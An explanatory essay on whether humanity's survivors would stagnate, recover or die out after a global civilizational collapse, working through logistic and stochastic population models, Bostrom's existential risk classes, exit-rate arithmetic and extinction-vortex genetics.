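# Would humanity stagnate for long after a civilizational collapse, or soon recover or die out?

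## What do stagnation, stability and recovery mean after a global catastrophe?

A civilizational collapse is a steep and lasting worldwide fall in population or in the complexity of economies and institutions. An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. According to the EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse as one of three main types of existential catastrophe. No worldwide collapse has happened yet. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) points out that Rome and the other familiar collapses were local, and that advanced societies elsewhere could continue the progress of those that failed.

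Suppose a disaster, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or a hostile machine intelligence, kills 999 people in every 1,000. Of 8 billion people, 8 million remain, scattered over the continents, and no power station, refinery or fertiliser plant works. That is still more people than Bostrom estimates were alive 10,000 years ago, when about 5 million people all lived by hunting and gathering.

The descendants of these survivors could rebuild, die out, or live for hundreds of generations as farmers and herders without industrial technology. Recovery here means regaining industrial technology at roughly the level that existed before the disaster, and stagnation means that humanity survives but stays far below that level for many generations. Both terms refer to technology rather than population, so a world of 200 million people with iron ploughs and no electricity would still be stagnant.

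Extinction is permanent, but a recovered civilization can collapse again. Stagnation can end in recovery or extinction, and its exit rate is the chance per year that it ends in either of these ways. The dispute is over how small that rate could be.

### What "stable" can mean

Whether the stagnant state would be stable depends on what "stable" means. *Accounting for effects of growth rate when measuring ecological stability* notes that even within ecology the word covers several related concepts, whose measures sometimes disagree. Three meanings matter for the fate of the survivors. A state can be stable in that small disturbances die out, as a ball in a bowl rolls back after a nudge. It can be what physicists call metastable, which means that it withstands small disturbances and can last very long but is certain to end. Or it can be absorbing, which means that nothing that enters it ever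 leaves.

A simple model shows how far these meanings come apart. The logistic equation describes a population with limited room:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of people, g is the growth rate per head when land is plentiful, and K is the carrying capacity, the number of people an environment can support with a given technology. When N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows at nearly the full rate g. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop. When N is above K, the bracket is negative and the population shrinks.

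Suppose g is 1 per cent a year and K is 200 million, roughly Bostrom's figure for world population in the year 1. The 8 million survivors would grow to 100 million after about 320 years and 190 million after about 610. Growth then tails off, and if nobody improves on ancient farming, the population stays at about 200 million but has no industry.

The stagnant state is stable in one sense, because small disturbances to it die out. When N is close to K, the gap x between them follows dx/dt ≈ −gx, so it shrinks in proportion to e^(−gt) and loses about 63 per cent of its size each century. If a plague kills a tenth of the 200 million people, leaving 180 million, the population recovers to 192 million after one century and 199 million after three.

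The equation even implies that the population stays at K for ever. But it also implies that half a person could repopulate the Earth, because it treats N as a continuous quantity that can become very small without reaching zero. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, review models in which people come in whole numbers and births and deaths are partly a matter of luck. In these models the population fluctuates around K. Very rarely, a long run of bad luck takes it to zero, where it stays because nobody is left to have children. Given unlimited time, extinction has probability one. K, though stable in the equation, is therefore transient in the more realistic version of the model, as is every other population size above zero. *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes* explains that a size is transient in the mathematical sense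 if the population reaches it only finitely many times.

How long is the wait? Assaf and Meerson (2016), in *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations*, give a formula for a population in which each individual would have B offspring on average if there were no crowding. With time measured in average uncrowded lifetimes, the mean time to extinction is approximately

τ ≈ √(2πB/M) · 1/(B − 1)² · exp[M(1 − 1/B − (ln B)/B)]

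where M sets the size of the habitat and the carrying capacity is K = M(1 − 1/B). The time that the population needs to return to K after a small disturbance is much shorter, about 1/(B − 1). Take B = 1.5. The return time is then two lifetimes whatever the size of the population. The mean time to extinction is about 70 lifetimes for a carrying capacity of 20, about 13,000 lifetimes for 50, and about 115 million for 100. For 8 million it is a number with more than 650,000 digits.

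Once the population has settled near K, its chance of extinction per unit of time is constant at 1/τ, so a population that has already lasted for ages is no more likely to die out soon than a young one. This is the same exit rate as before, but counting only exits through extinction.

On these figures, chance variation in individual births and deaths would never drive a population of 8 million extinct before the Sun made Earth uninhabitable. But real populations also face droughts, cold years and epidemics, which hit everyone at once, and a larger population gives much less protection against these. In the classical models that Ovaskainen and Meerson review, strong variation in the environment makes the mean time to extinction grow only as a power of the carrying capacity, K^c, where c is twice the growth rate divided by the variance of the growth rate. If c is 1, a carrying capacity ten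 times as large makes the mean time to extinction ten times as long. Mathematicians have established this result only for populations that grow slowly. If bad conditions come in long enough runs, the risk of extinction no longer depends on K. The size of the stagnant population is therefore a poor guide to how long it would last, unless we also know how severe its bad centuries would be.

The logistic model assumes stagnation from the start because it holds carrying capacity (K) fixed, which rules out growth through technological progress. A better plough, a new crop or a working steam engine raises K and so replaces the old equilibrium with a higher one.

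### Long stays without any balance

A state can also last a long time with nothing holding it in place. Suppose the bowl under the ball slowly flattens into a very gentle slope. The ball no longer sits in a hollow, but it barely moves for a long time. *Transient phenomena in ecology* calls this a ghost attractor and treats it as one source of long transients. It defines a long transient as a regime that persists for a long time but only seems stable, and that ends in a change much quicker than the regime itself. This change can happen without an outside shock.

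Pasion and Magpantay (2026) use a stricter version in *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems*. They choose one quantity to watch and measure the time T_s until it begins to change faster than some threshold s. A starting point counts as transient if T < T_s < ∞, where T is whatever the observer considers a long time. The upper bound excludes systems that stay slow forever. Other quantities can keep changing while the watched one barely moves. Between two epidemics, infections can stay near zero for years while the number of people without immunity rises, and then the disease returns. Similarly, an observer who tracked only the level of technology after a collapse might see no change for a thousand years while literacy slowly spread, or while the survivors used up the last scrap metal from the old cities.

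People living in such a state probably couldn't tell from the record alone whether it was permanent. Francis, Abbott and colleagues write in *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems* that ecological systems often look steady for dozens to hundreds of generations before they shift, and that observers often find it difficult or impossible to tell such a period from a permanent one. In a grassland experiment at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, years of added nitrogen replaced a varied community of native grasses with two European species. After researchers stopped adding nitrogen, the soil returned to its original state, but the European grasses stayed for decades. Both communities may be stable in poor soil, in which case the natives will return only if somebody intervenes. Or the European grassland may be drifting very slowly past an unstable balance point and will eventually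 give way unaided. The decades of observation fit either explanation. In similar plots in England, where workers mowed twice a year and removed the litter, the variety returned quickly. Survivors of a global collapse would have no one outside to intervene in this way, so they could remain stuck if their condition was stable, whereas a temporary one would eventually end without help.

### How long is long?

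Three time scales help give meaning to words like "long" and "permanent", and the shortest is the human generation. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimates an average of 26.9 years between parent and child, based on the pattern of mutations in people's genomes.

The next duration is 10,000 years, or about 370 generations. A stagnation of this length would last about as long as the time since the first farms in the Middle East.

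The longest timescale is how long Earth could support people at all, by convention about one billion years, or 37 million generations. Newer work suggests this is somewhat low. The Sun is gradually brightening, and Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, modelled two ways this could kill off plants. If the weathering of rock keeps drawing carbon dioxide out of the air, plants starve in 1.35 billion years by the usual threshold, or in 1.84 billion if some species can live on much less carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide holds steady, the planet becomes too hot for most land plants in 1.68 billion years and for all of them in 1.87 billion. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, tested whether chemical reactions on the ocean floor could make this happen sooner,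 and found that more than a billion years remains likely. These are limits for plants, and people without advanced technology might well die out sooner (Haqq-Misra and Wolf's limit for most land plants is a temperature of 50 °C), so a billion years is still a reasonable round number.

A state that lasts 10,000 years is long on the first scale but negligible on the third, where it is one part in 100,000. People can therefore disagree about whether to call a stagnation lasting even when they agree on all the facts about it.

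### Where the question comes from

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he supposed most people would think the opposite. Civilization is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so the second war would prevent nearly all of the history that humanity could have had.

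Parfit expected two different groups to agree that a war that kills everyone would be much worse than one that leaves survivors. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would point to all the future happiness lost. Others, who care little for that sum but value the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would say that the highest achievements of these kinds still lie ahead. Matthew Rendall quotes one estimate that the war that kills everyone is about a million times worse, if one counts the people who would never live.

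Parfit's comparison of the two wars assumes that the surviving 1 per cent go on to have something like the long history he describes. If they die out after 500 years, the wars differ only by those 500 years of hard living. If they stay poor for as long as the Earth lasts, a utilitarian still sees a vast difference between the wars, but someone who cares chiefly about science may see little.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) treats permanent stagnation as one of four classes of existential risk. The classes are defined in relation to technological maturity, Bostrom's term for capabilities close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that wastes most of the possible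 value and cannot be put right. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

Permanent stagnation has three subclasses. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its current economic and technological capability and never regains it. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. In a recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and rises again. The case of the 8 million could become an unrecovered collapse or the first round of a recurrent one. Plateauing doesn't require a loss of technology, so a world that kept today's technology forever would also be permanently stagnant in Bostrom's sense.

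"Permanent" is also weaker here than it sounds. Bostrom adds in a note that the cycles of recurrent collapse go on for a very long time but end in human extinction, without humanity ever reaching maturity. Only the failure to reach maturity is permanent. That blurs the boundary with the first class. A remnant that farms for 50,000 years and then dies out meets both definitions, because it has survived without reaching maturity and has also gone extinct before reaching it. Bostrom doubts that humanity could stay between extinction and maturity indefinitely. If he is right, much of what the scheme classifies as stagnation is slow extinction or delayed recovery.

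### Why the answer matters

Bostrom's most cautious estimate of humanity's potential assumes a billion people on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of about a century each. If the survivors of a catastrophe level off at 200 million and stagnate for 10,000 years, about 20 billion lives are lived in that period, or two millionths of the total. If recovery follows, the delay has used up one part in 100,000 of the billion years. Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years "brief" compared with what a mature civilization could achieve afterwards. If extinction follows, practically all of the 10^16 lives are lost, and the 10,000 years of stagnation hardly reduce that loss.

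The totals change if stagnation lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable. Two hundred million people for a billion years make 2 × 10^15 lives, a fifth of Bostrom's cautious total. A utilitarian who expects humanity to stay on Earth would then have to rank endless stagnation far above early extinction, provided that the lives were worth living. The ranking changes little for someone who thinks humanity could settle other star systems, because a billion years of farming on one planet is tiny compared with Bostrom's lower bound for that future, 10^34 years of human life.

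How bad a transient stagnation is depends mostly on the odds that it ends in recovery rather than extinction. If the 8 million survivors have a 90 per cent chance of eventual recovery, the disaster immediately kills nearly 8 billion people and removes about a tenth of humanity's long-term prospects. If the chance is 10 per cent, it removes nine tenths of those prospects, and Parfit's two wars are much closer in badness than he believed.

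## Why might a stagnant state be expected to end?

The relative odds of recovery and extinction determine how bad stagnation is only if it ends in one of them. Bostrom gives a general reason to think it would, which applies to every condition between bare survival and technological maturity, including today's and that of a world of farmers after a collapse.

### A narrow band

Bostrom distinguishes two levels of technological capability. The lower is the minimum people need to survive, and the upper is technological maturity. Humanity has so far lived between the two. Bostrom argues that the longer the period we consider, the less likely humanity is to stay between them throughout.

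A stagnant world lies in the lower part of this band. Its people can rise above the band only after regaining industrial technology, and they can fall below it only by dying out. Either would end the stagnation, so if humanity is bound to leave the band, the stagnant state must end by then at the latest.

One reason to expect stagnation to end in renewed progress is that technology accumulates. Useful techniques pass from one generation to the next, so each generation tends to start from a higher point than the last. Under Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How the sand is poured affects where it piles up first, but the box eventually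 fills if the pouring continues.

The conjecture can hold even if reaching technological maturity takes many hard steps, because as long as each step is feasible, the process takes longer but still ends. A permanent barrier would have to be something other than a series of feasible steps, such as a need for enormously complex systems that nobody could build by trial and error, and it would have to block every route to maturity. Survivors of a collapse would have an advantage, since their ancestors had already shown that each step to industrial technology was feasible, at least with the fuels and ores available at the time.

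The conjecture holds only if technological development does not effectively cease, and a stagnant world might not meet that condition. Bostrom grants that development was too slow to notice for most of human history. Much of the evidence that today's condition will not last comes from the speed of modern change, including an increase of some 3,700 per cent in world output over the twentieth century, and a stagnant farming society would have no such growth to extrapolate.

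The downward exit needs less argument, because the chance that extinction has already happened can only rise as time passes.

If each century brings a 1 per cent chance that humanity either breaks out of stagnation or dies out, the chance of remaining stagnant for 100 centuries is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 centuries it is about 0.004 per cent. A smaller chance per century lengthens the wait, but over unlimited time the chance of remaining stagnant still falls towards zero. Bostrom allows an exception if the chance of a breakout "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate".

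Bostrom therefore argues that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must give "an account of why recovery would not occur". He lists some possible reasons. The disaster might destroy a resource that recovery requires, or the human gene pool might degenerate beyond repair. Somebody might also discover a way for tiny groups to bring down a civilization, and the knowledge might prove impossible to erase. A stable world government could also block progress with constant surveillance and drugs that alter people's motives, but those tools require advanced technology, so they could more easily hold back a society near today's level than one of scattered farmers. In the earlier paper, Bostrom found it hard to think of any plausible collapse that people would survive but never be able to rebuild from.

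In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) similarly expect civilization in its present condition to "either die out or transform". They point to past mass extinctions on Earth and to the upheavals that farming and industry have caused.

How narrow the band looks on a graph depends on the choice of scale, and Bostrom describes the drawing as only a schematic. The band's width matters if technology drifts up and down at random. A random walk that starts n steps from either edge takes n² steps on average to reach one of them, so a band twice as wide holds it four times as long. But if something pulls technology back towards the middle, the walk can take vastly longer, just as a population that keeps returning to its carrying capacity takes vastly longer to die out by chance. This might happen, for example, if every gain in food went into feeding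 more children and left nobody free to experiment. Bostrom's argument still holds in that case, because the pull makes escape rare without making it impossible. However, the stay could be so long that its eventual end had no practical importance.

### Two exits with constant rates

A model with two numbers makes the argument more exact. Let r be the chance per year that a stagnant world recovers and e the chance per year that it goes extinct. Together they make up the exit rate. If S(t) is the chance that the world is still stagnant after t years, then

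dS/dt = −(r + e)S, which gives S(t) = exp[−(r + e)t]

If recovery has a constant rate of r per year and extinction a constant rate of e per year, stagnation lasts 1/(r + e) years on average. At every moment, recovery is r/e times as likely as extinction, so the chance that stagnation ends in recovery is r/(r + e).

As an example, r could be 1/10,000 and e could be 1/1,000,000. This r is only a round number, because estimates of recovery time are very rough and depend, according to *how long until recovery after collapse*, on how much the survivors have lost and how far they must advance. This e is close to a limit based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives that limit as a yearly chance of natural extinction probably below 1 in 870,000.

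With these rates, the mean stay is about 9,900 years, and 99 per cent of stays end in recovery. Half end within 6,900 years. About 36 per cent last more than 10,000 years, but only 4 in 100,000 last more than 100,000. In the next table, e stays the same and r varies.

| Chance of recovery per year (r) | Mean stay in years | Stays that end in recovery | Stays that end in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
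| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90,900 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0% | 100% |

When the recovery rate r is much larger than the extinction rate e, extinction hardly affects how long stagnation lasts, because recovery almost always comes first. In this range, a recovery rate ten times lower makes stagnation last about ten times longer and makes extinction before recovery about ten times more likely. Once r is well below e, lowering it further changes little, because extinction already ends nearly every period of stagnation.

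In this model, stagnation lasts at most a million years on average, even with no prospect of recovery. That is about 0.1% of the billion years or so for which Earth may remain habitable. For the average to reach a billion years, r and e together would have to be about a thousand times smaller than e alone is here. Each period ends at the first recovery, and if the new civilization also collapsed, a new period of stagnation would begin.

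### When nobody knows the rate

The figures so far assume that r is known. Nobody has seen a worldwide collapse, so any estimate of r is partly a guess, and averaging over the guesses changes the answer more than one might expect.

Suppose we are 90 per cent confident that r is 1/10,000 but give a 10 per cent chance to the possibility that recovery is impossible, so that r = 0. The mean stay is then

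0.9 × 9,900 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 ≈ 109,000 years

This mean stay is eleven times the old one, and the chance of extinction rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. Yet the median stay, which half of all stays exceed, rises only from about 6,900 years to 8,000. A minority of very long stays accounts for the rise in the mean.

Nearly all of these very long periods of stagnation occur in worlds where recovery is impossible. Such worlds make up 10 per cent of the total at the start, 11 per cent of those still stagnant after 1,000 years, 23 per cent after 10,000 years, 94 per cent after 50,000 years, and more than 99.9 per cent after 100,000 years.

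These proportions affect what survivors should conclude from their own history. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes a long collapse from an irreversible one, since a society's capacities can stay low for centuries while recovery remains possible. Consistent with this, the model implies that a thousand years without an industrial revolution would be very weak evidence that one could never come, but 50,000 years would be strong evidence.

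The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer future ahead of them the longer they have already lasted. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this tendency, often taken as a sign that a thing is growing sturdier, also arises when the chance of ending is constant but unknown. For example, an atom of an unidentified radioactive isotope does not become more stable over time, but each hour it survives makes it less likely to be a short-lived isotope, so our estimate of its remaining life rises. Similarly, a stagnant world could look increasingly permanent even if nothing about it changed.

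The effect is stronger if the possible rates spread all the way down to zero. Ord works out the case in which the rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K. The chance of lasting t years is then

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

where the e in the exponent is the mathematical constant rather than the extinction rate. For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), which shrinks far more slowly than an exponential. Let K be 1 in 1,000 per year. The chance that stagnation lasts 10,000 years is about 10 per cent, and the chance that it lasts a million years is still 0.1 per cent. If the rate were known to be the average of the range, 1 in 2,000, those chances would be 0.7 per cent and, for any practical purpose, zero. A world that had already been stagnant for 10,000 years would have roughly an even chance of another 10,000, and one that had been stagnant for 100,000 years an even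 chance of another 100,000.

Even so, 1/(Kt) goes to zero, so this uncertainty delays the end of stagnation but doesn't prevent it. Ord also shows that the effect fades if the rate cannot be lower than some fixed amount. For a stagnant world, the rate cannot be lower than the extinction rate e. As long as some disaster could still kill everyone, periods of stagnation much longer than 1/e years are rare, however little we know about recovery.

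This weakens Bostrom's demand for an account of what would block recovery. Someone who cannot give one might still reasonably assign a small probability to an obstacle that nobody has thought of. If that probability is 1 per cent, the mean time spent in stagnation doubles to almost 20,000 years, and the chance of extinction doubles from about 1 per cent to 2. The failure to name an obstacle is a good reason to think that most stagnations would end in recovery, but a much weaker reason to ignore those that would not, because they add so much to the average length of stagnation and to the risk of extinction.

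### When the rate falls

An exit rate could also change as the centuries pass. In that case, the chance of never leaving depends on the sum of the yearly rates over all future time:

chance of no exit = exp(−total of the exit rate from now to infinity)

Stagnation has a positive chance of lasting forever if the yearly chances of leaving it, whether by recovery or extinction, add up to a finite total over all future years, and no chance if the total is infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same condition to existential catastrophe and find that a civilization can avoid it forever only if the yearly risk falls fast enough to keep the total finite. For a stagnant society, however, a falling yearly rate is bad if it is the chance of recovery that falls.

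Suppose the exit rate after t years is

h/(1 + t/s)², with h = 1/10,000 and s = 5,000 years

The exit rate starts at the level of the earlier example, then falls to a quarter of that after 5,000 years and a ninth after 10,000. Its total over all time is h × s = 0.5, so the chance that the stagnation never ends is exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent, even though the exit rate is above zero in every year. Most exits come early. By 5,000 years, 22 per cent of these worlds have left stagnation. By 10,000 years, 28 per cent have, and only about another 11 per cent of the worlds ever leave after that.

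*Survival Strategies* (2008) uses a measure that helps to explain how an endless future can carry so little risk. It converts a falling risk into the number of years at the starting level that would add up to the same total. The paper applies this to data on ageing hard drives, among other things. In the stagnation example the number is s, or 5,000 years, so the chance of escape over all future time is no greater than it would be over 5,000 years at the original rate.

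Whether a stagnant state is certain to end depends on how fast its exit rate falls. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong 2012) considers risks that shrink in proportion to 1/t^a, and shows that their total over time is finite when a is greater than 1 but infinite when a equals 1. If the stagnant world's exit rate were h/(1 + t/s), without the square, its end would again be certain. It could still take a long time, since 7 per cent of such worlds would remain stagnant after a million years and about 1 in 450 after a billion.

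Bostrom's argument thus proves only that a stagnant state ends with probability one if the yearly chances of leaving it add up to infinity. These chances can vary, and can even fall towards zero if they fall slowly enough. But that they add up to infinity is an assumption about the world, and a narrow band on a graph cannot establish it.

The chance of recovery could fall or rise over time, and Baum and colleagues give reasons for both in the case of survivors who have lost farming. The first generations would remember that farming works, and could still find modern seeds and livestock, which yield far more than the wild species that the earliest farmers had. Both advantages would fade if nobody used them. *fruit picking as an existential risk* raises a similar worry that a society could eventually run out of technical information left over from earlier civilizations. On the other hand, soils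 damaged by industrial farming would slowly improve, which would favour later attempts.

These losses probably stop at some point. Once the survivors have lost all their manuals and improved seeds, they are roughly where their distant ancestors were, and those ancestors invented farming and later industry. If that could happen again at any steady rate, however low, the rate summed over all future time is infinite and the exception does not apply. The rate could keep falling towards zero only if something kept getting worse forever, or if the first industrial revolution depended on something that is now gone.

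The recovery rate might also fluctuate. Baum and colleagues note that the climate has swung between long cold periods and warm ones that come about every 100,000 years. They suggest, as a rough starting estimate from very sparse data, that only one warm period in three suits the invention of farming. Survivors who missed one suitable period might then wait some 300,000 years for another. Their recovery rate would be zero for most of that time, but suitable periods would keep recurring, so its total over time would still grow without limit. However, if e is 1 in 1,000,000, the survivors have a 26 per cent chance of dying out during a gap of that length.

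The extinction rate is even less likely to fall to zero. Scattered settlement protects people against local disasters in the same way that, as Sandberg and Armstrong describe, one backup copy can replace another that is lost. If ten regions each had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing all their people in a given century, and neighbours resettled any region that emptied, the chance of all ten emptying in the same century would be 1 in 10^20. Over a billion years, that adds up to about 1 in 10 trillion. But an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption could strike every region at once, and Sandberg and Armstrong note that indefinite survival is impossible if such shared risks never diminish towards zero. People without industry could store more grain, but they could not deflect an asteroid. After a billion years or so, the brightening Sun would end the stagnant state anyway.

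A more realistic version of the falling-rate example therefore makes only recovery less likely over time. In this version, r follows the formula with the square, while e stays at 1 in 1,000,000 per year. Added up over all future years, the exit rate is now infinite, so stagnation is certain to end, as Bostrom argued. It lasts about 614,000 years on average. About 39 per cent of these worlds recover, nearly all of them early on, and the other 61 per cent die out.

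## How does a small population spiral to extinction?

A yearly extinction risk of one in a million might be about right for a world of several million farmers, but a few dozen isolated people would face a far higher one. Their risk would also rise as their numbers fell, so each loss would make the next more likely. The biologists Michael Gilpin and Michael Soulé named this process the extinction vortex in 1986. According to ConservationBytes' *The extinction vortex* (2008), nobody truly measured it until Fagan and Holmes (2006), in *Quantifying the extinction vortex*, traced ten animal populations to extinction.

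### One turn of the vortex

Imagine 50 people in an isolated valley, where a flood kills 20. Chance now affects the remaining 30 much more. If they have ten babies over the next few years, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least seven are of the same sex, which leaves few possible couples in the next generation. With 100 babies, the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 1 in 13,000. The young people who find partners are increasingly likely to marry relatives, and the children of relatives die young more often. The population shrinks again, and the next flood or fever strikes a group that is smaller and more closely related. Population growth may also fall because there are too few people to find partners or work together, which ecologists call an Allee effect.

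*Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) gives a formula for how much individual luck affects a population's growth. Such luck gives the yearly growth rate of a population of N a variance of V₁/N, where V₁ measures how much individuals differ in the births and deaths they contribute in a year. If each year brings 4 births and 3 deaths per 100 people, independently of one another, V₁ is 0.07. Among 30 people, luck then typically moves the growth rate up or down by about 5 percentage points a year, far more than the average growth of 1 per cent. Among 8 million people, it moves the rate by less than a hundredth of a point.

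### Inbreeding

Small populations also lose genetic variation. Let H be the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random from the population, differ. A population of Ne people has 2Ne copies of each gene, and two copies in the next generation have a chance of 1/(2Ne) of descending from the same one. The variation left after t generations is therefore

H(t) = H(0) · (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. It is usually well below the headcount, because some people have no children, others have many, and the population grows and shrinks over time. After 100 generations, or about 2,700 years, a population with Ne = 50 keeps about 37 per cent of its original variation, while one with Ne = 5,000 keeps about 99 per cent.

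The same formula shows how quickly everyone becomes related. Biologists measure inbreeding by the chance that a person's two copies of a gene are identical because both come from the same ancestor. For the child of first cousins, this chance is 1 in 16. With Ne = 50, the average person reaches that level after six or seven generations, even if nobody marries a known cousin. With Ne = 5,000, this takes about 645 generations, or 17,000 years.

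The best evidence of what this would do to people comes from *Associations of autozygosity with a broad range of human phenotypes*, which measured inbreeding in the DNA of more than 1.4 million people. Inbreeding at the first-cousin level was associated with 55 per cent lower odds of having children. If 80 in every 100 people would otherwise become parents, that would fall to about 64. The effects also held among full siblings, who grow up in the same family and differ in inbreeding only by chance. Social differences between families in which cousins marry and other families are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

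Inbreeding also lowers children's survival. In *Genetic and reproductive consequences of consanguineous marriage in Bangladesh*, deaths before the age of five rose almost in proportion to inbreeding and were most common among the children of double first cousins, who share all four grandparents. Stronger inbreeding in a harsher setting can do much more damage. In *Inbreeding depression in red deer calves*, a study of wild deer, 62 per cent of outbred calves survived their first year, compared with less than 15 per cent of calves as inbred as the offspring of a brother and sister. Most of the extra deaths came in winter.

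With Ne = 50, the average person would be as inbred as those calves after about 29 generations, or 770 years. Such a population would probably suffer less than the deer did, though, because when inbreeding builds up slowly, many of the harmful gene variants it exposes disappear along with the people who die of them. Newcomers can also undo much of the harm. The Florida panther was in steep decline until conservationists brought in several animals from healthy populations (Williams, McRae and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling the extinction vortex*). Inbreeding would therefore be most dangerous to survivors who stayed isolated for centuries, and much less dangerous to small bands that exchanged marriage partners.

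### Mutational meltdown

Over much longer periods, new harmful mutations can also shrink a small population. Natural selection removes most of them from a large population, but in a small one chance can outweigh selection, so a mildly harmful mutation sometimes spreads until everybody carries it. The population then has slightly fewer surviving children and shrinks a little, which gives chance even more influence over whether the next mutation spreads.

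Lynch and Gabriel (1990), in *Mutation Load and the Survival of Small Populations*, named this a mutational meltdown. They simulated populations that began free of harmful mutations and acquired new ones every generation. Asexual lineages rarely lasted longer than 10,000 to 100,000 generations. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so two parents can have a child with fewer harmful mutations than either parent. In the simulations, this shuffling practically stopped the meltdown once the effective population size exceeded "a dozen or so".

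Newer work puts the threshold for decline much higher. Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, used estimates of human mutation rates and effects. Many human mutations do so little harm that selection cannot reliably remove them even from a large population, so a population lasts only if helpful mutations make up for the damage. A smaller population produces fewer helpful mutations, a shortage they call mutational drought. They find that helpful mutations just offset harmful ones at a population of about 3,700, or about 4,600 once they account for selection on one gene interfering with selection on others. Below that size, fitness falls. These figures depend on how common helpful mutations are, which they assume to be one for every thousand harmful ones.

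Their formulas imply that a population with an effective size of 500 would take about 365 generations, or nearly 10,000 years, to lose a tenth of its fitness. If the population could grow by 1 per cent a year when land is plentiful, or about 31 per cent per generation, mutations would take some 25,000 years to cancel out that growth, or less if the population shrank along the way. An epidemic or famine would probably wipe out a group of 500 long before then. Lande's earlier *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation* similarly argues that, for wild animals, ordinary births and deaths usually matter sooner than genes.

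### How much does size protect?

As the earlier formulas showed, the average time to extinction grows almost exponentially with carrying capacity if individual luck is the only danger, but only as a power of it if bad years strike everyone at once. Lande's model allows a direct comparison of the two. The population grows at an average rate r until it reaches the carrying capacity K, and it dies out when only one individual remains. With individual luck alone, the average time to extinction T for all but very small K is

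T ≈ e^(a(K − 1)) / (raK), where a = 2r/V₁

If shared good and bad years are the only danger, and they give the growth rate a variance of V, then

T = (2/(Vc)) · ((K^c − 1)/c − ln K), where c = 2r/V − 1

The −1 in c is there because fluctuations reduce long-run growth. A population that loses half its members and then grows by half ends up at three quarters of its starting size. Over many years, growth averages r − V/2 rather than r.

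The table gives the average number of years to extinction for a population that grows by 1 per cent in an average year, with V₁ at 0.07 as before. In the last three columns, good and bad years typically move the growth rate up or down by 10, 12 or 14 percentage points.

| Carrying capacity | Individual luck only | 10 points | 12 points | 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 million | 9,000 | 1,900 | 800 |
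| 5,000 | a number with 620 digits | 1 million | 21,000 | 3,900 |
| 8 million | a number with nearly a million digits | 1.6 billion | 440,000 | 14,000 |

Even 50 people are fairly safe from chance in individual births and deaths in this model, which ignores inbreeding and the need to find a partner. But 8 million people last only 18 times as long as 50 under the strongest swings in the table. If the swings are stronger still, long-run growth turns negative and the average time to extinction (T) grows only with the logarithm of the carrying capacity (K). Lande concludes that a large starting population then delays extinction very little.

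Swings this large would be extraordinary for the whole world's population. A bad harvest in China need not coincide with one in Peru, so good and bad years would partly cancel out across 8 million scattered people. Rare disasters that strike every continent are a more plausible threat, and Lande's model covers these too.

Suppose a disaster kills 90 per cent of people everywhere, and the surviving population then grows by 1 per cent a year. It needs about 230 years to regain its former size. It would take seven such disasters in quick succession to destroy a population of 8 million. If the disasters strike at random, once every 1,000 years on average, the population lasts about 2.8 billion years. It lasts 4.6 million years if they strike once every 500 years on average, and 56,000 years if they strike once every 300.

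If the average gap between disasters is shorter than the 230 years a population needs to regrow, the population shrinks in the long run. With a gap of 200 years, a population of 8 million lasts roughly 6,000 years and one of 8,000 lasts roughly 2,500, so a thousandfold difference in size little more than doubles the survival time. Size makes no difference if a single disaster kills everyone.

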